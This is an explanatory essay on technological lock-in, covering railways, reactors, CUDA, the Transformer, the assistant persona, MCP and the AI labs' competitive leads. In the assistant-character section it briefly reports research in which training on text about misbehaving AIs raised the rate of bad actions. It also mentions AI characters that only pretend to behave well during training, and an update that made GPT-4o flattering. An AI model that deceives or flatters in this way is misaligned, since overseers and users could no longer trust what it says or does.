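In nuclear power, a government decision gave one design an early lead. Most of the world's civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the reactor and slow neutrons. According to Puffert's summary of a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan, American engineers adapted this design from submarine power plants. The government hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War because demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology was politically more valuable than finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained so much experience with light water that it remained the sensible choice for new plants, even after the political reason for haste had gone.

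Cowan's account fits a variant that Arthur considered the most common case in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, and by the time these change, it is too far ahead for others to catch up. In the earlier numerical example, this would mean that only type R customers arrive at first and only type S customers afterwards. Five type R customers would be enough to lock in A permanently, but after only four, the first type S customer would choose B. The first customers' needs decide the outcome without any accident in the order of arrival, much as the navy's needs did for reactors.

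The study gives good reason to think that an early choice shaped the industry, but it is harder to show that the choice was bad. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have been better with as much development, but none received it, so there was no direct comparison. The mistake, if there was one, may also have been unforeseeable. In a later theoretical paper, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, Cowan described how each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. An electricity company has little reason to pay for an experiment that will mostly benefit others. But a government could have paid for more experiments before settling on a design, so any error would have been partly avoidable even though nobody knew in advance which reactor was best.

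### How lock-ins end

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, describe lock-in as a state in which market demand and technological development reinforce each other. They argue that a rival can break through only after a third influence, such as government policy, disturbs this reinforcement. In simulations they report, even very large changes in the strength of network effects usually left the leader in place. When a change did dislodge the leader, the market tended to switch entirely to the other technology, as Arthur had warned it might. These results come from models, but several historical lock-ins ended after outside changes of this kind.

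Some farmers control pests with predatory insects, but pesticides drifting from neighbouring fields kill the predators, so farmers in an area tend to use the same method. Puffert notes that new pests or growing resistance to pesticides have occasionally broken these local lock-ins.

Britain's railways kept using small coal wagons even though larger, modern ones would have cut their operating costs by about 56 percent, according to an estimate by the economic historian Peter Scott. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations protected their rights, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the fleet. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and coal mines following the Second World War. Puffert regards this as strong evidence that a costly lock-in can persist even when people know about it.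 Under Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, the lock-in would count as avoidable only if the savings exceeded the cost of changing the ownership and regulation, which Scott did not calculate.

North American railways moved to a common gauge largely by themselves. They widely used six different gauges in the 1870s, but once demand for long-distance transport grew, companies merged or cooperated and soon adopted a single standard. Spain has kept a different gauge from France, partly because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. But Puffert observes that wherever railways have replaced a mixture of gauges with one standard, they have chosen one of the earliest gauges.

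VHS kept its lead only until film studios and electronics companies replaced videotapes with DVDs. A large library of tapes was no advantage in selling DVDs. The manufacturers had also agreed on a common DVD format in advance, so buyers did not have to guess which of two incompatible systems would win.

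## Early choices of chips, model designs and assistant character

In Arthur's model, customers choose once, nobody owns either technology, and each purchase makes the leader more attractive to the next customer. Three early technical choices in AI partly resemble this. Most laboratories came to train on Nvidia's chips, nearly all of them adopted the Transformer, and most chatbots play a polite, helpful assistant. All three choices have lasted for years, which could be because they had an early lead or because they are good.

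### Nvidia's chips and CUDA

Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006, according to *GPU Acceleration for Faster Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Game Systems* (2025). CUDA is a programming platform that lets people use the company's graphics processors (GPUs) for general calculation. GPUs suit neural networks because they carry out many simple operations at once, and neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, had already written CUDA code for a neural network when a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, persuaded him to try it on the ImageNet pictures. He trained the resulting network, AlexNet, on two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, as the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* recounts.

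*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than other ideas. Hooker's main example is neural networks. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs a "hardware fluke" because companies had developed them for video games. Several earlier projects to build special chips for neural networks had failed for lack of a consumer market.

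AlexNet made Nvidia's chips famous among AI researchers, but its success partly reflected CUDA's existing lead. Other researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs before 2012, and Krizhevsky was extending code he already had. If he had not entered the contest, someone else would probably have had a similar success on Nvidia cards within a few years. Nvidia's decision to develop CUDA, long before AI researchers were important customers, probably made more difference than AlexNet did.

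Nvidia's lead lasts mainly because of software. Koh (2026) explains in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* that a company that builds its products on CUDA ties all its code to Nvidia, so switching is a hassle, even to cheaper or faster chips. Programmers who move a CUDA program to another system have to rewrite how it divides up work, manages memory and coordinates its parallel parts. For a large scientific program this can take months, according to *Kaizen* (2026). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) ranks software as the largest practical barrier to using anything other than GPUs.

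Outsiders also do some of Nvidia's software work. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examined llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, and found that the project's core team and other contributors do most of the maintenance on its CUDA code. This leaves them less time to work on rival systems, so Nvidia's growth hurts its competitors as well as helping its customers. New model designs add to the competitors' disadvantage. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to run models from DeepSeek's V4-Flash family on 16 Huawei chips, in which Huawei's software was least mature for the newest parts of the design.

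AMD and the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads have responded by imitating CUDA. Their programming languages copy its commands so closely that a thin layer of extra code can make a CUDA program run on their chips. Typewriter makers similarly adopted QWERTY because typists knew it. Imitating CUDA makes programmers less dependent on Nvidia's hardware, but gives them even more reason to write in CUDA.

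AI may make it easier to switch away from Nvidia's CUDA. The best of the specialised models that *Kaizen* describes correctly translated 79 percent of test programs from CUDA to OpenMP, an open standard. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that whole projects are harder to translate, mainly because their files depend on one another. But it also describes a complete software library for neural networks that coding agents wrote with only high-level guidance from people. That library included new CUDA software, so AI can also add to Nvidia's advantage.

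### Google's TPUs and the other alternatives

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the main alternative. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, the most widely used Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024, which was twice the capacity shipped in the previous quarter.

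This growth is less dramatic compared with the whole market. The estimates in Epoch AI's quarterly chip table add up to about 283,000 H100-equivalents of TPUs in the last quarter of 2024, so shipments rose sevenfold in 21 months. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the capacity that all the main designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which would mean fivefold growth over the same 21 months. TPU shipments grew slightly more slowly than that through the second quarter of 2026, so their entire gain relative to the market came in the following quarter.

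Nvidia's dominance also depends on who is buying. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counted mentions of chips in openly published AI papers and added up the contracts laboratories have disclosed.

| Measure | Nvidia's share | Estimate from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip mentions in open AI papers, 2026 (projected) | about 91% | Air Street Press |
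| Market for high-end data-centre chips, late 2026 | around 80% | Koh |
| AI computing capacity in use, end of 2025 | over 66% | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | about half | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's disclosed contracts | 38% (10 of 26 gigawatts) | Air Street Press |
| Anthropic's disclosed contracts | 17% (1 of 6 gigawatts) | Air Street Press |

Much of the contracted capacity does not exist yet, and Anthropic has only partly disclosed its commitments to Google's and Amazon's chips. Still, the pattern makes sense if the cost of switching is mostly fixed. Suppose a rival chip does the same work for 20 percent less, and rewriting the software costs $50 million. A laboratory with a $10 billion order would save $2 billion on chips and should switch, but a university group that spends $1 million would save only $200,000 and should stay with Nvidia. CUDA could therefore lock in most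 users while the few largest buyers can still switch.

Shortages also help the alternatives to Nvidia. Leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, so a laboratory that cannot buy enough from Nvidia has reason to buy from another supplier. This works like the shortage of good dam sites in Arthur's hydroelectric example. The effect is limited because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them.

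Nvidia's lead therefore meets only some of Arthur's conditions. CUDA has strong increasing returns, but laboratories choose chips more than once. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. The technologies also have owners who can invest in them. Google could fund years of TPU development from its other profits and use the chips itself, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect from the owner of a promising latecomer. It then began selling TPUs to outside customers, including at least a million for Anthropic, according to SemiAnalysis.

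There is little evidence that buyers were locked into an inferior chip. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the newest TPU matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but Broadcom profits from TPU sales. AMD and other rivals were already winning customers before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

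Even a complete switch from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs would not end the hardware lottery, because both specialise in the same arithmetic. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on both GPUs and TPUs.

### The Transformer and its rivals

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update an internal summary after each. To train on a passage of 10,000 words, such a network must take 10,000 steps in order, however many processors are available. A Transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, a method called attention. This takes about 50 million comparisons for the same passage, but a GPU can do large batches of them at once as matrix multiplications. In *Attention Is All You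 Need*, Vaswani and colleagues (2017) trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia GPUs. The model beat earlier single models at translating English into French and took less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous best.

The Transformer also has an advantage that does not come from speed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared Transformers with recurrent networks of the same size. Both predicted words near the start of a passage about equally well, but the Transformers did better further on, where there was more earlier text to use. So suitable hardware helped the Transformer win, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

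State-space models are the best-studied modern alternative to the Transformer. Like recurrent networks, they compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, but they can process a passage in parallel during training. A Transformer keeps information about every earlier word, so its memory use grows with the text's length. Gu and Dao (2023) reported in *Mamba* that their state-space model matched strong Transformers at equal training compute, in tests of models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

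A model that relies on a fixed-size summary cannot repeat every longer text exactly. A summary of 1,000 bits, for example, can take at most 2^1000 values, too few to distinguish all possible texts of 1,001 bits. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024), led from Nvidia, found this weakness in practice when it compared models of 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. The pure state-space models equalled or beat the Transformer on many tasks but did worse at those that required copying or learning from examples in the prompt, such as looking up a number in a long phone book.

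A hybrid model that used attention in only 7 percent of its layers did better than either. It beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and the team predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast. This is good evidence that a pure Transformer was not the best possible design at that size, but weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger.

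Chinese laboratories soon tried hybrids in larger models, with mixed results. In 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot both released models in which about three layers in four replaced full attention with a method that needs less computation. MiniMax used a hybrid in its flagship model at the start of 2025, but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October because it found that the more efficient methods still had weaknesses in complex reasoning. The leading American laboratories publish few details of their designs, so outsiders can't tell how many of them use hybrids.

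State-space models also support Hooker's argument in one respect. Dao and Gu (2024) reworked Mamba, a rival to the Transformer, to do more of its calculation as matrix multiplication, which made its core layer two to eight times as fast on GPUs. Mamba had to become more like the Transformer to run well on the available chips. By the estimates Hooker cites, designing a chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea.

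*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around Transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts many words at once and then revises them. But this is a weak example, since most text diffusion models are built from Transformer layers and run on the same chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence hardware as well, because writing methods for chips that are not yet common helps create a market for those chips. Hooker herself noted that chip designers had started to support networks in which most connections are zero, which earlier chips handled badly.

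The Transformer has benefited from learning effects of the kind Arthur described. Engineers know how to train it at great scale, and each improvement in its software helps later users. But Arthur's customers had to choose A or B, whereas a laboratory can test a new design cheaply in a small model and adopt it in one layer while keeping the others. Other designs could therefore displace the Transformer gradually. Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened on different chips. Hooker concedes that this is hard to model, and evidence is scarcest for the designs that most needed other hardware.

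### The inherited assistant

A language model that has only learned to predict text has no character of its own. It can continue a politician's speech or a conversation between teenagers, depending on what comes before. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic had a model continue a conversation with a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant, to study how to make future AI systems safe. They put 14 fictional conversations at the start of the text to show how such an assistant would behave.

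nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that this improvised character had a lasting influence. A model predicts text by working out what sort of person would have written it, but in 2021 there were no such assistants to learn from, and the developers' description left most of the character undefined. The model had to fill the gap with whatever seemed likely. ChatGPT then made the character famous. People filled the web with its answers, complaints about it and discussions of what it was like, and later models learned from this text how an AI assistant behaves. Anthropic itself has since published a similar theory of how assistants work, in which the model simulates a character whose traits largely determine its behaviour.

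Part of this chain is well documented. OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, to be "helpful, honest and harmless", goals they took from the Anthropic paper. Other developers then deliberately copied ChatGPT. The team behind Vicuna, an open chatbot released in March 2023, trained it on about 70,000 user-shared conversations, most of them with ChatGPT.

Accidental inheritance is harder to measure, but some models give the wrong name for themselves. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the model often identified itself as ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li et al., 2024) tested 27 models and found that 7 were confused about their identity. It compared the models' answers and concluded that the confusion came from errors by the models, not from developers secretly reusing one another's systems. A model that has not learned its own name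 may well give the name that appears most often in its training data. This suggests that text about earlier chatbots affects later ones, but a name is a shallow trait that a developer can correct with a little extra training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) provides better evidence from an experiment that trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about AIs that behave badly made the models choose bad actions more often in tests, while extra documents about AIs that behave well reduced the rate from 45 to 9 percent. Later training as an assistant reduced these differences but did not remove them. The results show that training text about AI can shape a model's character, but not how much ordinary web text has done so, because the mixtures were artificial.

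Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay *the void*, but doubted that public discussion of future alignment problems has a substantial effect on models. Another reader argued that many different characters would behave well during training, including some that are only pretending, and that what a model has read may help determine which of them it becomes. This reader expected the problem to be smaller for Claude than for most models, because people at Anthropic had thought hard about its character.

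Anthropic went further in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for Claude, in which it explains at length why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic uses the constitution in training. It encourages Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that can differ from stories about AI, from other AI systems and from earlier versions of Claude, in a deliberate attempt to break the inheritance that nostalgebraist describes. Developers can also change a model's manner quickly. OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering with a single update in April 2025, and withdrew it within days, after users complained.

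The basic role has survived all this rewriting. Claude is still supposed to be helpful and honest, and so are most of its rivals. But Amanda Askell, the lead author of the 2021 paper, also led the writing of the 2026 constitution, so some of the continuity may come from people and not from training data. Others might have invented much the same assistant anyway. A week after Anthropic's paper appeared, DeepMind published a description of its Gopher model, which its researchers had turned into a chatbot with a prompt that described a knowledgeable, polite and truthful AI assistant. The papers came out so close together that neither team is likely to have copied the other.

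The assistant's character is therefore closer to a default than to what Arthur calls lock-in. Each popular chatbot adds to the text used to train later ones, which resembles increasing returns. But developers can train a different character without waiting for others, and the cost of doing so does not keep rising as the old character spreads. It is also unclear whether the inherited character is bad. A fairer test would train one model only on text from before 2022 and another on newer text, give both the same assistant training, and compare the results.

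### The Model Context Protocol

Connection standards fit Arthur's model more closely. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools, such as calendars and databases. Without a standard, connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could take a thousand connectors. With a standard, each application and tool needs only one, or 110 in all. The standard becomes more useful to application developers as more tools adopt it, and to tool developers as more applications do.

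OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP in the spring of 2025. In December, Anthropic handed MCP over to a foundation under the Linux Foundation and reported more than 10,000 active public servers offering tools through it and 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly, but support from Anthropic's direct competitors is strong evidence of adoption.

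OpenAI had made an earlier attempt with ChatGPT plugins, which it launched in March 2023 and closed about a year later, so an early start and a very large audience were not enough to establish a standard. MCP may be easier to replace than a railway gauge, since a tool can support two standards at once and coding agents can write much of the extra software. As with Nvidia's chips, MCP's wide use does not show that a better standard lost.

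## Whether the first leading laboratories stay ahead

OpenAI released the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, and by late 2026 its closest competitor was a company its former employees had founded. An early leader like this could matter by staying ahead or by shaping how its rivals behave, even if they overtake it. A laboratory could also stay ahead for years without influencing anyone.

### What could preserve a lead

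Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more computing power (compute), which helps to produce better models. You and Bye (2026) describe this loop in *An update on AI’s most important number*. It is a form of increasing returns for a company rather than a technology. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, so a richer laboratory also learns sooner which ideas work.

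Money buys people too. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

A third advantage may come from user feedback. A laboratory that runs its models on its own servers can see which answers people accept and train on that information, while a developer whose models people download cannot. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that this could let closed laboratories pull ahead, though so far the idea is mostly conjecture.

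The leader can also use its best model for its own research before anyone else has access. If this made its research 20 percent faster than a follower's, its lead would grow by more than two months a year, even without any other advantage. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that such gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but that they would probably become much larger within a few years. Because the effect gets stronger as models improve, past evidence is a poor guide to whether the leader will stay ahead.

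### What erodes a lead

Ideas spread quickly between laboratories. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Staff who leave also take knowledge with them. But Epoch AI points out that rich laboratories hire their rivals' researchers and read their papers too, so this spread of knowledge does not clearly favour laboratories that are behind.

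Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, favours followers because a leader has no stronger model to copy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, against 79.8 percent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can make up for much but not all of a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

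Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese opinion piece, recalls that Anthropic then strengthened its defences and that Chinese laboratories released little of note for about two months. Some people concluded that the laboratories had depended on copying. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models in October 2026, makes that harder to believe, though Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defences improved. A leading laboratory can stop distillation completely by keeping its best model to itself, but then it cannot sell access to it.

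Customers can switch between models much more easily than between chips. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the model on the day of its release by giving an existing tool a new web address, because Moonshot's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, and the rest mainly from subscriptions. Many of its customers could therefore cut their spending at short notice. A company that has built its internal systems around one laboratory's agents would probably find it harder to leave than a programmer trying out a new model.

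### Changes at the top

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

These figures exaggerate how often the leading company changed. Three of the six longest leads ended only because OpenAI released something better itself. For example, o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI held the lead for more than six months in a row. Some changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI's index put Google's Gemini 3 Pro about two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in a version from late 2025, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the 2026 version.

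People who compare answers without knowing which model wrote them also find the leaders hard to separate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, which uses a chess-style rating system. Under the standard formula, a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53 percent of comparisons. Anthropic led DeepSeek by 79 points, which corresponds to winning about 61 percent.

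The group of leading laboratories has changed much less than the order within it. On Epoch AI's index, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had the top score since GPT-4's release, and all three were working on large language models by 2021. This does not prove that an early start kept them there, because Google had money, chips and researchers before it had a chatbot, and those would have helped it whenever it began.

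Latecomers with enough money have come close to the leaders. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and three years later it was second on the Arena leaderboard. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was about 11 points behind Google's best model on the capabilities index in spring 2025. Mark Zuckerberg then offered top researchers very large pay packages. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was about three points behind the leader.

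### Revenue and users

OpenAI lost its lead in revenue during 2026. The table uses You and Bye's figures for annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | 15% |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | about $40 billion | $65 billion | 62% |

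For sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic records the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI records only what the platform passes on. This inflates Anthropic's share but probably does not explain the reversal. Tech Brew, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported second-quarter 2026 revenue of $11.6 billion for Anthropic and about $6.7 billion for OpenAI. For accounting to explain the whole gap, cloud platforms would have had to keep about 42 percent of everything Anthropic's customers paid, including those who bought from it directly.

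Anthropic overtook OpenAI with less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it spent just over 40 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's far larger audience did not keep it ahead either. It has kept its early lead in consumer chatbots, and ChatGPT has more than a billion active users, but most of them pay nothing, and the recent boom in revenue came mainly from tools that write software.

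Google's position is the opposite of what a simple theory of accumulated advantages would predict. It owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity and can put its models into Search, Android and Gmail. Yet Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites an informal survey in which fewer than one percent of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding. Informal surveys are weak evidence of market share, but some Google DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to stop using Claude.

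### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are models that anybody can download and run. To measure their lag, researchers take the best open-weight model on a given day and find how long ago a closed model first did equally well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a different capability index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

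| Followers | Period | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking ability only | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Chinese models, open or closed | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

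The four-month estimate favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, probably because their developers work harder at public benchmarks. In addition, closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

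So far the lag has neither disappeared nor grown steadily, as it should if the leaders' advantage were self-reinforcing. The open-weight flagships that Raschka lists were behind at release by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1), 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo). But the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a constant lag of four months now represents nearly twice the difference in capability that it used to. Four months may make little difference to a company that wants a cheap assistant, but they could be very important to a government worried about cyberattacks.

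### Long-term computing contracts

Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing show how expensive it has become to stay at the frontier. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company also disclosed about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

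Contracts on this scale could make today's leaders harder to displace in two ways. First, Anthropic told investors that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Suppose the leader pays $2 for an hour of chip time under a long contract and a newcomer pays $3. If both use the chip equally well, the leader can set a price at which the newcomer loses money on every customer. Second, the contracts use up supply. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

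The same contracts are also a risk to the company that signs them, because it has to pay even if its customers leave. Anthropic has reason to want longer deals, since it gave the cost of short-term compute as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. But it had only $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so most of the $895.4 billion must come from future sales or new investors.

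If a leading laboratory fails, others can still use its data centres. Musk's xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis, with the capacity of about 300,000 H100 chips, to catch up with its rivals. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, which will pay up to $15 billion a year for that and part of a second site. Long contracts therefore probably raise the cost of joining the leading group more than they protect any one member, and they do little to stop Google, which owns its chips. Even a lead that looked secure on these grounds would fall far short of the permanent dominance by one power that some philosophers worry about.

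### What the founders passed on

When DeepMind began in 2010, few respectable researchers said openly that they were trying to build human-level AI. Its early investors included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Google bought the company in 2014 after reportedly agreeing to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

OpenAI was founded partly in response to that purchase. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The founders made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would not need to earn a return for investors. They had pledges of $1 billion but received much less, and by 2019 they had decided a nonprofit could not raise enough for the computing power they wanted. They set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

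Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 after disagreements about its direction and its approach to safety. Some of them had led work on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more compute. They still shared OpenAI's central bet on scale but objected to how OpenAI was handling it. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023, also in opposition to OpenAI.

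| Laboratory | First legal form | Later form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | Private company (2010) | Part of Google since 2014, merged with the Google Brain research group in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit (2015) | Company with capped profits (2019), then a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation (2025) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation (2021) | The same, with a trust that can elect most of the board |

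A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. This arrangement addresses the same concern as OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return.

People who did not want one company to control AI kept founding new companies, which increased competition. DeepMind's lead influenced who its competitors were and their stated aims. It is less likely to have determined whether there would be competitors at all, because Google's own researchers published the Transformer, and Microsoft, Meta and Chinese technology companies all had the money to use it.

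### Organisational imprinting

Sociologists have studied whether an organisation's founding conditions have a lasting effect on it, which they call imprinting. The idea goes back to Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations of the same kind tend to appear in bursts and keep features of the period in which they appeared. In the twentieth century, for example, industries that predated the factory still relied more on unpaid family workers than later industries did. Stinchcombe gave three possible reasons why such features last. The original form may still work best, tradition and vested interests may protect it, or the organisation may face too little competition to have to change. In the first case, a company founded today would choose the same form, so its survival is not evidence of path dependence.

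The Stanford sociologists James Baron and Michael Hannan tested imprinting on nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s. Each company was at most ten years old and had at least ten employees when it entered the study. Interviewers asked what the founder had originally thought about why people would want to work there, how managers would control the work, and how to choose new staff. The answers allowed 36 combinations but clustered around five, which Baron and Hannan called blueprints. In a "commitment" company, for instance, people would stay because they felt they belonged, and in a "star" company because the work was challenging and their colleagues exceptional.

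Baron, Hannan and Diane Burton (1999) reported in *Building the Iron Cage* that companies whose founders had wanted a bureaucracy later employed more managers and administrators than otherwise similar companies. The difference was largest in comparison with companies that had a commitment blueprint. In *Labor Pains* (2001), they found that changing the blueprint made more employees leave, especially the longest-serving, and that these departures harmed the company's later performance.

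This is fairly good evidence of persistence, but founders described their early ideas years later, companies that failed very young never entered the sample, and founders may have chosen blueprints that suited their business. The studies also concern how companies employ people, which is quite different from whether a laboratory delays a dangerous model.

*Labor Pains* suggests how an imprint could pass from one laboratory to another. When a company abandons its founding ideas, the employees most attached to them are the most likely to leave, and they may start a company of their own. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI less than two years after OpenAI set up its commercial arm. That timing fits the mechanism, but a single case can't establish it, and the founders had other reasons to leave.

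### The case for convergence

However, the leading laboratories have become much more alike than their founding statements suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train Transformers, sell chatbots and coding agents, publish safety frameworks and sign enormous computing contracts. Anthropic held back a version of Claude in 2022, partly to avoid speeding up a race. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a flagship model, and Google followed in October. 佘 notes that all three companies had been calling for a slowdown in frontier AI at the time.

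AI companies have often abandoned their founding promises when keeping them became expensive. OpenAI stopped being a pure nonprofit after less than four years. In February 2025, Google dropped the pledge in its principles not to develop AI for weapons. Mark Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was preparing to release its next model closed and promising open versions later. Baidu moved the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success. In each case, the cost of competing or a rival's example explains the decision better than the company's origins do.

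Laboratories have converged less in governance. Competition for customers gives a laboratory little reason to prefer one kind of board to another, so founders' ideas are more likely to last there. Anthropic, for example, has kept its trust while preparing to sell shares to the public. The harder test will be whether investors tolerate the trust after the listing.

Laboratories can also converge on something an early leader happened to choose. Moonshot accepts requests in OpenAI's format because so many programmers already had software that used it. This makes it easy for customers to leave OpenAI, though they keep using its format.

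## What contingency means and what repeated experiments show

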